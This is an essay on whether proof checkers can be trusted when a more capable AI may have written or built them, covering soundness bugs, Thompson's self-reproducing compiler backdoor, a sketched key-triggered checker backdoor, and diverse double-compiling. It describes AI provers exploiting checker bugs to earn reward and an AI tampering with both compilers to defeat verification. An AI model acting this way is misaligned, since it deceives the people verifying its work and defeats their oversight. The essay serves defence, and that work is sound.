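# Trusting a proof checker that a more capable AI may have shaped

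## What a proof checker guarantees and what it takes for granted

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows a fixed rule of logic. Mathematicians use checkers to settle whether long proofs are right, and engineers use them to show that software or a chip design behaves as intended. A checker also helps when two parties don't trust each other, because the less able one can run the other's proof through the checker instead of taking their word for the argument. AI systems now write many such proofs, so the more able party may be an AI, and that same AI may have influenced the checker.

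*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People write formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Most of a proof assistant is there for convenience, including a readable language, a library of earlier results, and small programs called tactics that search for the tedious steps. Only one small part, the kernel, decides whether a proof passes. As long as the kernel is correct, mistakes in the tactics can at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

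### A very small proof

Three rules are enough to prove that "B and A" follows from "A and B". The first allows an assumption to stand as a line of the proof. The second allows either X or Y to be derived from "X and Y". The third allows "X and Y" to be derived from X and Y on separate lines. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, includes all three in a short table of logical rules.

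1. A and B (assumption)
2. B (right half of line 1)
3. A (left half of line 1)
4. B and A (lines 2 and 3 joined)

The checker verifies line 2 by looking up line 1, confirming that its connective is "and", and comparing the right half of line 1 with line 2. It verifies line 4 by comparing the left half of line 4 with line 2 and the right half with line 3. None of this depends on what A and B mean. If somebody changes line 2 to C, the comparison fails and the checker rejects the proof.

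A checker is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from the axioms, and one missing check can make it unsound. Suppose a rule is meant to take the right half of "X and Y", but the programmer forgot to check for the "and", so the rule also works on "X or Y". A prover can then prove "0 = 0", extend it to "0 = 0 or 0 = 1" (a legitimate step, since only one alternative has to be true), and take the right half, which is 0 = 1. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a false statement, so this checker would now certify everything. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can turn such an error, called a soundness bug, into a proof of the statement False that Lean accepts.

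A program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, but no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists. Barendregt and Wiedijk treat this contrast between checking and finding proofs as the basis of the whole technology. Checking requires no insight, though it can take a lot of time and memory. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years to write. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams puts its main text at 1.3 billion elementary steps, which one ordinary processor can replay in about five hours along with part of the supporting calculation. Another part of that calculation, some 23,000 inequalities, needs about 5,000 hours of processing.

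In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales reports that it ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days to generate. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year to read it, so anyone who accepts the theorem on the strength of this formal proof is relying on a checker.

### The logic and the program

"The checker is sound" combines two claims. The first is that the rules of its logic never lead from true statements to a false one. The second is that the program applies those rules and no others. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison set these out as separate things to verify, for a kernel of only about 400 lines.

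The evidence for Lean's logic is mathematical. Lean is based on the calculus of inductive constructions, a form of type theory. Hales cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 translation of a version of this calculus into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the set theory, which few mathematicians expect.

That evidence does not carry over to the program. HOL Light has one of the simplest and best understood logics of any proof assistant, but Adams obtained a theorem stating "false" in it with a few lines of code. HOL Light stored the name of each logical constant as a string, and its programming language, OCaml, let users overwrite the characters in a string. Adams renamed the constant T, for truth, to F, had the kernel match the theorem T against F, the constant for falsehood, and then changed the name back.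 The logic was unchanged and every kernel rule worked correctly, but the session now contained a proof of falsehood and no trace of how it got there.

### The trusted computing base

The fault in that example was in the programming language, outside the kernel's rules. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for every component whose failure could make the verifier accept something false. Here, "verifier" means the people, the checker, the compiler and the hardware together. A component is called "trusted" because the verifier depends on it, whether or not anyone has good grounds to trust it. For a person who reads a theorem on a screen and believes it, the base has six layers.

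1. The specification and its definitions. The specification is the formal statement that the proof is supposed to establish. Lean's developers warn that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anybody intended. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's behaviour, which turns out to presume that the program always finishes. The proof is correct and close to useless.

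2. The kernel. Sizes vary a good deal. Against the few hundred lines of HOL Light, Adams counted about 13,000 in the logical core of Coq, and thought that very few people fully understood them.

3. The compiler and runtime. The compiler translates the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the runtime manages memory while they execute. If the translation is wrong, the program that runs is not the program that people read. Some proofs depend on the compiler a second time: a Lean tactic called native_decide compiles a calculation, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. A bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a security firm, described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), depended on just such an axiom.

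4. The operating system. It loads the checker, hands it the proof file and keeps other programs out of its memory. The documentation for comparator, Lean's tool for checking suspect proofs, counts the operating system and the hardware in the trusted code base of the sandbox, the walled-off environment in which the tool builds a proof.

5. The chip. Proofs about software use a model of the processor and memory, and the physical device can depart from the model. With the technique known as RowHammer, an attacker reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows.

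6. The display. Adams made HOL Light print a theorem that reads "there is an x such that every y equals x", which is false of the numbers. The real theorem said only that some x equals a certain variable. Adams had given that variable a name containing the symbols for "every y", and the screen showed the name as though it were part of the formula.

Published figures for the size of a trusted base usually cover only the top of this list. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines, which include the logic, the safety property to be proved and the checker, but not the compiler, the operating system or the chip.

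### Pollack's question and the de Bruijn criterion

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asked what it would take for a reader to believe a proof too long to read. The example was a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which did not yet exist. Pollack split the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the file really is a derivation in the stated logic, and a machine can answer it. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end means what its author claims. Only a person can answer the second question, but the work is manageable because the reader needs to read only the final statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions on which the statement depends, not the thousands of lemmas in between.

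To judge the machine's part, Pollack proposed that the reader study a small checker instead of the proof. If the checker is simple enough, understanding it is no harder than following a conventional journal argument, and that understanding applies to every proof the checker accepts.

This works only if the proof comes in a form that a small program can read. A proof assistant's user normally writes a proof script, a series of instructions for running tactics, which is meaningless without those tactics. A proof object records the elementary steps of the proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a small program can check its proofs independently. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, says the main attraction is that a person who wholly distrusts the proof can write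 the checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic.

Not every proof assistant produces a proof object that can be checked separately. In the LCF design, which goes back to Robin Milner's work in the 1970s, the kernel performs each step and then discards it, keeping only the resulting theorem. This saves a great deal of memory but leaves no record to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that was running at the time. Proof objects also have drawbacks. A proof that contains a long calculation must either record every step, and become enormous, or leave the calculation to the checker, which then has to be a larger program.

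Pollack thought that a small checker left the question of trust open, because a person can read a few hundred lines of code but not the compiler, operating system and processor that the checker depends on. Proving those correct would produce another formal proof too long to read, which would itself need a checker, so the same question would arise again. Even a complete proof would apply to a model of the chip, and only experiment can show that the physical chip matches the model. The only solution Pollack saw was a computer simple enough to understand directly, on which people could check the verification of a more realistic machine.

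Pollack thought a fault in the computing platform was unlikely in practice to make a checker accept a bad proof, and he found it "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. Adams also put the hardware and supporting software among the "lesser concerns".

### Accident and search

Both judgements are reasonable for accidental errors. A random memory fault will usually crash the program or spoil a good proof, and it can produce a false theorem only if it strikes in one of very few places. Soundness bugs in the kernel are also hard to trigger by chance. Adams lists one in Coq that involved data types with more than 255 constructors, the basic ways of building a value. An honest mathematician might work for decades without defining such a type.

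Someone trying to prove a false statement would try 256 constructors early on, because programs often store small numbers in a single byte, which can only hold values up to 255. So a bug's rarity in everyday use gives almost no protection against a prover that searches for it. Such a prover can also practise in private on its own copy of the checker and submit only the attempt that works. There are plenty of bugs to find. The 2026 essay counted 74 closed and 9 open reports labelled as proofs of false in Agda, another proof assistant.

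An AI may search for bugs in a proof checker without any malice. If developers reward it during training whenever the checker accepts its proof, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid proof. The essay predicts that such cases will become more likely as these tools improve.

Opinion on this point has changed. In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who hides a faulty verification, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on screen, and thought that designing a proof assistant to guard against this "smacks of paranoia". Lean's developers now treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious by default, and list "unaligned AI" (AI whose aims conflict with those of its users) among the cases that need their strictest checks.

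### Three ways to shape a verifier

A stronger prover, here an AI more capable than the people checking it, has three ways to gain an advantage over a verifier.

A more capable AI can write the verifier's tools. If it wrote the kernel, an error like the missing test for "and" might be deliberate. The error would be in the source code, where a careful reader could find it, and this is the best reason for keeping kernels short. But even careful readers miss errors. In the article on auditing, Adams altered a 24-line sample of HOL Light code so that it proved a false theorem, and didn't tell readers until several pages later.

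A more capable AI can influence the tools that build the checker, such as the compiler or the scripts that assemble the finished program. Reading the checker's source code would not reveal the tampering, because the source code itself is unchanged. Ken Thompson showed this in 1984 with a compiler that inserted a backdoor absent from the source code of the program it compiled.

The AI can also find flaws already in the verifier's tools and exploit them through the proof, without needing access to the tools. A proof script is particularly dangerous because it is a program. Lean's developers warn that merely building a hostile one can compromise the user's computer, after which no further check can be trusted. Their comparator tool therefore builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof object, and checks it outside the sandbox with Lean's own kernel, an independent checker called nanoda,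 or both. Using two checkers helps to the extent that they fail in different places. Adams cautions that the benefit shrinks if one team wrote both or if they share critical code. An AI that had written or advised on both would be a similar shared influence.

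## Thompson's compiler backdoor, which the source code does not show

Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, built a compiler that put a secret password into Unix. People could read all the source code, including the compiler's, and find nothing wrong. The password existed only in the binaries, the files of machine instructions that a computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his published award lecture, explains the trick in three stages.

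### The three stages

Stage one is a program that prints its own source code. It stores a piece of text once and uses it twice, so it doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself. An English version is: Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following this instruction reproduces all of it, including the quotation. Thompson pointed out that such a program can also carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

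Stage two concerns facts that survive only in a binary. The C compiler is itself a C program, so the binary of an older version has to compile each new one. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab, a character with the numeric code 11. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v to the language. The natural source code would make the compiler output \v whenever it reads \v, but the existing compiler doesn't support \v yet and rejects that line. So the programmer writes 11 instead, compiles, and installs the result. The new compiler supports \v, so the programmer can change the 11 to \v. The number 11 then appears nowhere in the source code, but each compiler binary still contains it and copies it into the next one.

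Stage three uses both tricks for a backdoor. Thompson changed the compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and make it accept a second password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have spotted that change, so Thompson added another, which recognises the compiler itself:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add "also accept the secret password" to source
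    if source is the compiler:
        add these four lines to source
    translate source into a binary
```

The self-printing technique lets the program add "these four lines" to something else. Thompson compiled this version once, installed the binary, and put the original source code back.

### Two rebuilds from clean source

Thompson remarked in 2023 that nobody had ever asked for the code. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, then did, and *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) shows it at work on an emulated Unix of the 1970s. It is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox compiled the same clean compiler source with different compilers:

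| Compiler used | Source compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest compiler | Clean compiler source | 10,724 bytes, no backdoor |
| Tampered compiler (rebuild 1) | Clean compiler source | 12,918 bytes, with backdoor |
| Output of rebuild 1 (rebuild 2) | Clean compiler source | 12,918 bytes, identical to the output of rebuild 1 |

In rebuild 1, the tampered compiler reads the clean compiler source. Its test for the login program fails and its test for the compiler succeeds, so it adds the hidden lines to its copy of the source in memory and compiles that copy. The file on disk never changes. Rebuild 2 works the same way because the output of rebuild 1 contains both tests. Cox installed this compiler, rebuilt it once more, and used it to compile the clean source of the login program. The password "codenih" then gave access to the root account, which has full control of the machine.

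Compiler developers often test a new compiler by having it compile itself repeatedly and confirming that the output stops changing. Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a tampered compiler can pass this test, as happened in rebuilds 1 and 2, which produced identical files. The trick is not limited to old software. Cox wrote a version for the current Go compiler, and the backdoor was still there after he deleted the changes from the source and reinstalled the compiler from clean files.

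### The Air Force report and the trial at Bell Labs

Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document". It was *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), in which two Air Force officers examined Multics, an operating system that supplied many of the ideas in Unix. Because an intruder might patch trap doors straight into the binaries, they suggested that customers rebuild the system from source. But the compiler for PL/I, the language of Multics, was itself written in PL/I, and they warned that a trap door in it could insert others into the operating system and reinsert itself whenever the compiler was recompiled. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), this warning led to a US government rule that makers of systems in the highest security class had to build new versions with a compiler kept under strict change control.

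The two officers also tested whether anyone would notice an ordinary trap door. They planted one in the Multics development system at MIT. It was harmless unless someone changed a single instruction. They confirmed that the manufacturer, Honeywell, delivered it to the Pentagon, and their report even hinted at it. Auditors at General Motors found the trap door about a year after the report came out, when it returned an odd error.

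Thompson ran a trial too, around 1975, by having another group at Bell Labs copy the tampered compiler. Accounts of the outcome differ. Wheeler wrote that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox, who compared several tellings, concludes that the group noticed the compiler growing each time it compiled itself and eventually got back to a clean one. A bug in Thompson's code added an extra zero byte at each rebuild. Thompson recalled that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was, which fits both accounts fairly well. Programming mistakes exposed both hidden programs, and a more careful author might have avoided them.

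### Infections of real compilers

The Induc virus, which antivirus firms identified in August 2009, attacked Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. According to F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009), it altered a standard library file that Delphi adds to the programs it compiles. Each of those programs then looked for Delphi on any machine where it ran and altered the library there. Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) says that the virus spread unnoticed for several months because it did no damage. But Induc did not alter the compiler's own binary, and it left a clean copy of the library beside the infected one. Like other viruses, it spread when people ran infected programs.

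In 2015, XcodeGhost got into iPhone apps through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's development software. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* found the malicious code in one extra file inside installers uploaded to a Chinese file-sharing service. Every app built with such a copy included the code, and the company's follow-up, *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, counted more than 39 infected apps, including WeChat. A developer could remove it by installing Apple's own version. Induc and XcodeGhost both put code into programs whose source was clean, but neither had Thompson's second change, which survives a rebuild of the compiler.

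### A backdoor for a proof checker

A proof checker is an easy target for the same attack. The compiler recognises the kernel's source and adds one test, which runs before the real checking starts:

```
check(proof):
    if proof contains the secret key: accept      (added by the compiler)
    accept only if every step follows a rule
```

The key can be a long random number disguised as something like a variable name. The checker then accepts good proofs and rejects bad ones, except when a proof contains the key. Testing won't find the backdoor, because nobody hits a 40-digit number by chance. Karger and Schell protected one of their trap doors with a key for the same reason. An attacker using the login backdoor needs some way to reach the password prompt, but the stronger prover can put the key in its proof, because the verifier runs whatever proof it sends. One success is enough, since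 anything follows from a false statement.

HOL Light meets the conditions for the full attack, because its kernel is an OCaml program and the OCaml compiler is written largely in OCaml. A prover could cheat once without the self-reproducing part, because one tampered compiler is enough to build a tampered checker. The self-reproducing part matters when people use the checker for years and rebuild their tools from source.

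*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* raised this danger in 2003 and noted that all proof verification systems face it. Proving a compiler correct doesn't remove the danger by itself. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program says. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) points out that the proof no longer guarantees this if somebody has tampered with the compiler's binary.

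### Recognising the target

The backdoor has to recognise the right program, and Thompson's code did this crudely, by matching exact text. It looked for a line of the login program that began with `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, and an extra space in that text would have prevented the match. To recognise the compiler, it looked for three lines in order. If a programmer had reworded the first, the next compiler would not have contained the backdoor, and nobody would have known. If the programmer had reworded only the third, the hidden code would have inserted a call to a routine without the routine itself, and the build would have failed with an error naming the missing routine.

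Wheeler calls this weakness "fragility" and thinks it helps defenders less than they might hope. An attacker can plant many narrow triggers, so that one still works when another fails. If something goes wrong, programmers may take it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

A more capable author could loosen this limit a good deal. It could study years of a project's edits and choose lines that programmers rarely change. If it also writes the compiler's new versions, it can leave those lines unchanged.

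A backdoor can also spread without reading source code at all. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, put a self-reproducing backdoor into strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. NixOS, a version of Linux, runs strip on nearly everything it builds, including each new copy of strip. The tampered tool attached extra machine code to every program it processed, so rewording the source could not stop it. A NixOS installer contained 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line, and all of them carried the code except Firefox, whose build skips strip. Everything built normally, and no functional test failed.

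The infected programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go. Running two checkers written in different languages may therefore not protect against the attack, because both may pass through the same strip program. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which parts that look independent fail for one shared reason. The added code wouldn't need to recognise a checker either. It could search for the key in whatever file a program was about to read and, on finding it, stop the program and report success. The drawback for the attacker is that this method infects thousands of files instead of two or three, and any one of them could expose the attack.

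No trigger can recognize every possible checker, however capable the trigger's author is, because no program can decide in every case whether two other programs do the same thing. That gives little protection to a checker that resembles existing ones. A more useful limit is that the AI is normally absent when the compiler runs, so the trigger can use only the recognition logic that fits unnoticed inside the compiler. A checker that people wrote later, in an unusual style, might well escape a trigger that depends on the checker's source code. This limit is weaker when the tool that writes or builds the software is an AI. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that coding agents that rewrite themselves can pass on a planted flaw to later versions, though less reliably than Thompson's compiler did.

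### Surviving change and staying hidden

Different changes could break Thompson's backdoor and the one in strip. Thompson's code inserts C source text, so it can keep working when the compiler is moved to a new kind of processor, but it depends on the wording of the source. The code in strip does not depend on the source, but it consists of instructions for one family of processors, and the prototype works only on certain kinds of program file. An attacker with enough skill and patience could combine the two.

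The backdoor is harder to hide in the binary, which has to contain the extra instructions. In Cox's run they made the compiler about 20 per cent bigger. Thompson's code switched itself off when a programmer asked to see the compiler's intermediate text, and Wheeler reports that Thompson also tampered with the disassembler, the tool that shows a binary's instructions in readable form. These measures work only while the inspector uses tampered tools, so an inspector who copies the binary to a machine the attacker has never touched can see the extra instructions.

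A subtler attacker might make the compiler remove code instead of adding it. Frama-C's *Attack by Compiler* (2013) suggests optimisations that silently delete a safety test from security software, which would look like honest mistakes if anyone found them. In a proof checker, the compiler might drop a test such as the one that confirms that a formula's connective is "and". The binary would then be slightly smaller than it should be.

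Even so, the tampering can affect the result only if it reaches the checker, and a checker can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes 803 lines of C that compile to 3,900 machine instructions. A patient person could compare those instructions with the source, which the paper's authors thought would certainly uncover a backdoor of Thompson's kind. They wouldn't need to examine the much larger compiler. But the comparison covers only the file examined, not the operating system or the chip.

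The attacker also has to get a tampered binary into use. *In Pursuit of Laziness* (2016), a programmer's blog that demonstrates the attack on the Rust compiler, argues that anyone with that much access could do similar damage by simpler means. Cox agrees that nobody needs Thompson's method, since most people never check the code they download. For most software, this is a good reason to worry about other things first. That reason is weaker for a proof checker because people read kernels closely, which gives an attacker more to gain from a method that leaves the source unchanged. An AI that already helps build and release compilers would also have the necessary access.

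### Thompson's moral

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rule is impossible to follow. Thompson said that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could have carried the attack just as well, and that a backdoor is harder to detect at lower levels. A person who wrote every line of a checker would therefore also need to make their own compiler and chip. Even then, they could make honest mistakes, as kernel authors do.

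The attack supports the narrower conclusion that a reader can't learn anything about a binary from source code without separate evidence that the two correspond. The reader can get that evidence without having written the source or the binary, by reading the machine instructions of a small program or by rebuilding a large one with a compiler the attacker couldn't have influenced.

The lecture's subtitle suggests instead that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Among people this is often sensible, since programmers have reputations and employers, and the law can punish them. Thompson ended the lecture by arguing that breaking into a computer should carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house. The advice doesn't help a verifier facing a stronger prover, because the verifier asked for a formal proof to avoid having to trust the prover.

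## Rebuilding a compiler to expose a hidden backdoor

Diverse double-compiling is a test for backdoors like Thompson's. A tampered compiler puts the backdoor back whenever it compiles its own clean source, so the test starts the rebuild with an unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. David A. Wheeler worked out the details, proved the method correct and tried it on real compilers in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Other programmers instead rebuild all their tools from a seed of a few hundred bytes, which a person can read, so that they don't have to start from a large binary that could hide a backdoor.

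### Two compilations and a comparison

Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its published source code S, and the binary of the second compiler T. In the simplest case, the makers of A say that they compiled S with an earlier build of S. The test is then:

```
X = the output of T when it compiles S
Y = the output of X when it compiles S
Is Y identical to A, bit for bit?
```

X will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely generate the same machine instructions. But X and A should behave alike, since both should be translations of S. Wheeler compares this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two working compilers turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so if A is a faithful translation of S, X and A should produce the same binary when they compile S, and that binary is A itself.

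X and A differ because different compilers produce different code, but this doesn't affect the test, which compares Y with A. Several readers raised this difference as an objection when Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* explained the method in 2006.

If A is the tampered compiler from Cox's experiment and T is an unrelated compiler with no backdoor, T compiles the source code S into a clean compiler X. X then compiles S into a clean file more than 2,000 bytes shorter than A, so the comparison fails. If the makers built A with an older version of the compiler, T first compiles the source of that older version, and the result then compiles S.

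### What a match proves

The argument from a match to an honest binary is short:

1. T translates S correctly, so X does what S says.
2. S describes a compiler that can translate S correctly, so Y is a faithful translation of S.
3. Y and A are the same file, so A is a faithful translation of S.

The argument does not depend on where A came from. Wheeler used an automated prover to find a 19-line formal version and verified it with a separate proof checker.

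A second proof shows that a clean A will always match under normal conditions. Without this proof, the test might reject every compiler, even clean ones. The proof also implies that a mismatch means at least one assumption is false. Tampering is one possibility, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

The compiler described by S must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Random numbers, memory addresses, timestamps, and the order in which parallel tasks finish can make the output vary. T doesn't have to be deterministic, because the test needs only one correct X.

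T must also handle the language the way S requires. For example, the C standard guarantees only that an ordinary integer can hold 16-bit values, so two correct compilers may treat a larger number differently. Many compilers are also written using extensions that other compilers don't support. But S is the only program T has to compile correctly, and T can be very slow.

Finally, T must not contain a backdoor that matches the one in A. Wheeler calls T "trusted" if there is good reason to think that nothing hidden in it affects this compilation, so T could still count as trusted if it contained a backdoor for some other program. The same condition applies to the operating system, the program that compares the files, and the tool used to copy A, since a tampered system could run one file and present a clean one for inspection.

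The consequences depend on which assumption fails. An erratic build or a difference in how the compilers interpret the language will usually cause a false alarm, which takes time to investigate, but a matching backdoor in T causes a false match.

### Wheeler's four tests

Wheeler tried the method on two C compilers and on a pair of Lisp compilers by a researcher named Goerigk, who had deliberately corrupted one of them.

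| Suspect compiler | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, a small C compiler | GCC | Match, after two small changes to tcc's source |
| Goerigk's clean Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Match |
| Goerigk's corrupted Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Mismatch |
| GCC 3.0.4, a version of the usual Linux compiler | Intel's icc 11.0 | Match, after a correction to the build process |

The corrupted Lisp compiler translated ordinary programs correctly and reproduced itself from the clean source, so it passed the tests that developers normally use. Wheeler's list of the differences between its binary and Y included code that has no legitimate use in a compiler. This code compared each input with the pattern of a login program and inserted something extra when it found a match.

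The first attempt with tcc failed for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. A bug made tcc generate longer forms of some instructions than necessary. It also stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but filled only 10, so the last two held whatever was already in memory. The GCC test failed at first because GCC's build scripts copied one library from the first stage into the second without recompiling it, although the documentation described a full rebuild. Wheeler took a long time to find each cause. The comparison can detect a difference of two bytes, but people then have to work out whether the difference is accidental.

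Wheeler's GCC test showed that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. Wheeler first hoped to test that binary, but Fedora had not recorded enough information for anybody to rebuild it exactly, so Wheeler made a new one for the experiment. The test used an old version of GCC because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile three newer ones. It also left out the assembler, the linker and the standard C library.

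### Malice in the source

A match means that A implements S. If S contains a backdoor, A will contain it too, and the two binaries will still match. If somebody removed the test for "and" from a proof checker's source code, comparing binaries would not reveal it. People still have to read the source, and it can mislead them. In 2003 somebody tried to slip two lines of code into the Linux kernel. The lines used "=" where a reader would expect "==", so the code changed a value instead of comparing it.

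An attacker can also put a backdoor in the source for a short time. Suppose version 2 of a compiler contains Thompson's code in its source and version 3 does not. If the developers build version 3 with version 2, the new binary carries the backdoor even though its source is clean. A reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 will miss the backdoor. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends repeating the test on every release before anyone compiles with that release.

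### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Diverse double-compiling depends on this. Reproducible builds are also useful on their own, because strangers can rebuild a program and compare results. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recommends such rebuilds against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where a hidden program on a build machine added a backdoor to the company's software. An independent rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different file from the one SolarWinds released.

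Debian, another version of Linux, has a long-running project to make all its packages reproducible. Timestamps are a major obstacle, and programmers now deal with many of them by giving the build a fixed date. Other differences occur when a program writes out a list in no particular order.

Reproducibility alone doesn't expose Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same tampered compiler gets the same tampered file. The backdoor in NixOS's strip program would also go undetected, since everyone who rebuilt a package would run the tampered strip. Diverse double-compiling adds an unrelated compiler, which these rebuilds lack.

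### Climbing from 357 bytes

T needs vetting too. Wheeler accepts that someone could test T with a third compiler, and the third with a fourth, but the series has to loop or stop at a compiler that people trust for some other reason. It could stop at a compiler built up from a seed that people can read.

GNU Guix, a Linux distribution and package manager, used to build its software from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries. The Guix manual says auditing them was "next to impossible". In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the builds of more than 22,000 packages now started from a 357-byte program.

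This seed, called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes each pair as one byte, ignoring comments. For example, its own source contains the line `58 # POP_EAX`. The digits 58 become the instruction to take a value off a stack, and the rest of the line is a comment for the reader. When hex0 processes its own source file, it produces a copy of itself. Guix counts the binary as source code because the digits and the binary hold the same information. A person with a processor manual could check all 357 bytes by hand.

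Each program in the chain builds a slightly more capable one:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Also work out jump addresses from labels |
| M0 | Lets the programmer write names for instructions |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of the C language |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a somewhat larger part of C |
| Mes and MesCC | An interpreter for the language Scheme, in about 5,000 lines of simple C, and a C compiler that runs on it |
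| TinyCC (tcc) | Compiles C well enough to build old versions of GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3, then newer versions | Compile the rest of the system |

The chain has to include old software because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, released in 2013. A plain C compiler can build only earlier versions.

Programmers have also used diverse double-compiling on the Mes C compiler, which is part of this chain. They built it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and got the same binary each time. Wheeler welcomes this as the first public use of the method by anyone but him, but thinks it adds only limited confidence because all three builds used GCC and much of the same surrounding software. The programmers later repeated the test with tcc.

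By August 2026 the route reached Clang 22.1.8, a current compiler for C and C++. *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a chain from the same seed to GCC 10.4.0 and then to Clang. The result compiled two widely used C++ libraries without changes, and all 236 tests that Zakaria ran passed. Support for other processors is less complete. In June 2026 a developer wrote in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that a tcc step now worked on 64-bit Intel-type and ARM processors, but the developer had not yet moved the changes into live-bootstrap, a related project.

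### What lies beneath the seed

These builds also rely on binaries other than the 357 bytes. Guix's 2023 chain ran on an existing Linux kernel, under a ready-made 25 MiB program that directed the early steps. Zakaria's build automatically audits every program it runs, and the audit lists two that the build did not make: the seed and a ready-made copy of bash, which carries out typed commands. The build also runs on an operating system, which could alter any file as the build reads it.

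The live-bootstrap project tries to remove the need to trust an existing operating system as well. The computer starts a tiny kernel, also built from hexadecimal digits, which runs the early compilers until they can build a larger kernel. According to a 2024 copy of the project's instructions, nobody can yet do this without outside preparation, because someone must first gather the files on an ordinary computer. The firmware that starts the machine and the chip that executes the instructions must still be trusted, and the seed provides no evidence about either.

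Starting from a small seed also leaves a lot of source code to read. Guix's chain includes TinyCC with 31 patches and several versions of GCC, and a backdoor in the source of any of them could spread to everything built on it.

### Camlboot and the OCaml compiler

Rocq, like HOL Light, depends on the OCaml compiler. Each release of the compiler includes a ready-made binary for compiling the compiler's own OCaml source. Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer tested the binary for version 4.07 in their Camlboot project, which they described in *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022).

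They wrote an interpreter for OCaml in a small subset of OCaml, and a compiler for that subset in Scheme. An interpreter runs a program directly from its source, so theirs could run the OCaml compiler's source without the official binary. They then used the interpreted compiler to compile its own source, and got a file identical to the official binary.

This rules out a Thompson backdoor in that binary, unless the Scheme system or the C compiler underneath carried a matching one. Anyone who builds a proof checker with a later version of OCaml would have to repeat the test, or rebuild each version in turn from 4.07. They would then know that the compiler matches its source, but would still have to examine the checker.

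### A prover with influence over both compilers

Suppose an AI has hidden some lines in A and has also altered T so that it recognises S and adds the same lines when compiling it. X then contains the lines and inserts them again when it compiles S, so Y is identical to A and the test reports a match. A single author of both compilers could easily make the bytes match, which two attackers working separately would almost never do.

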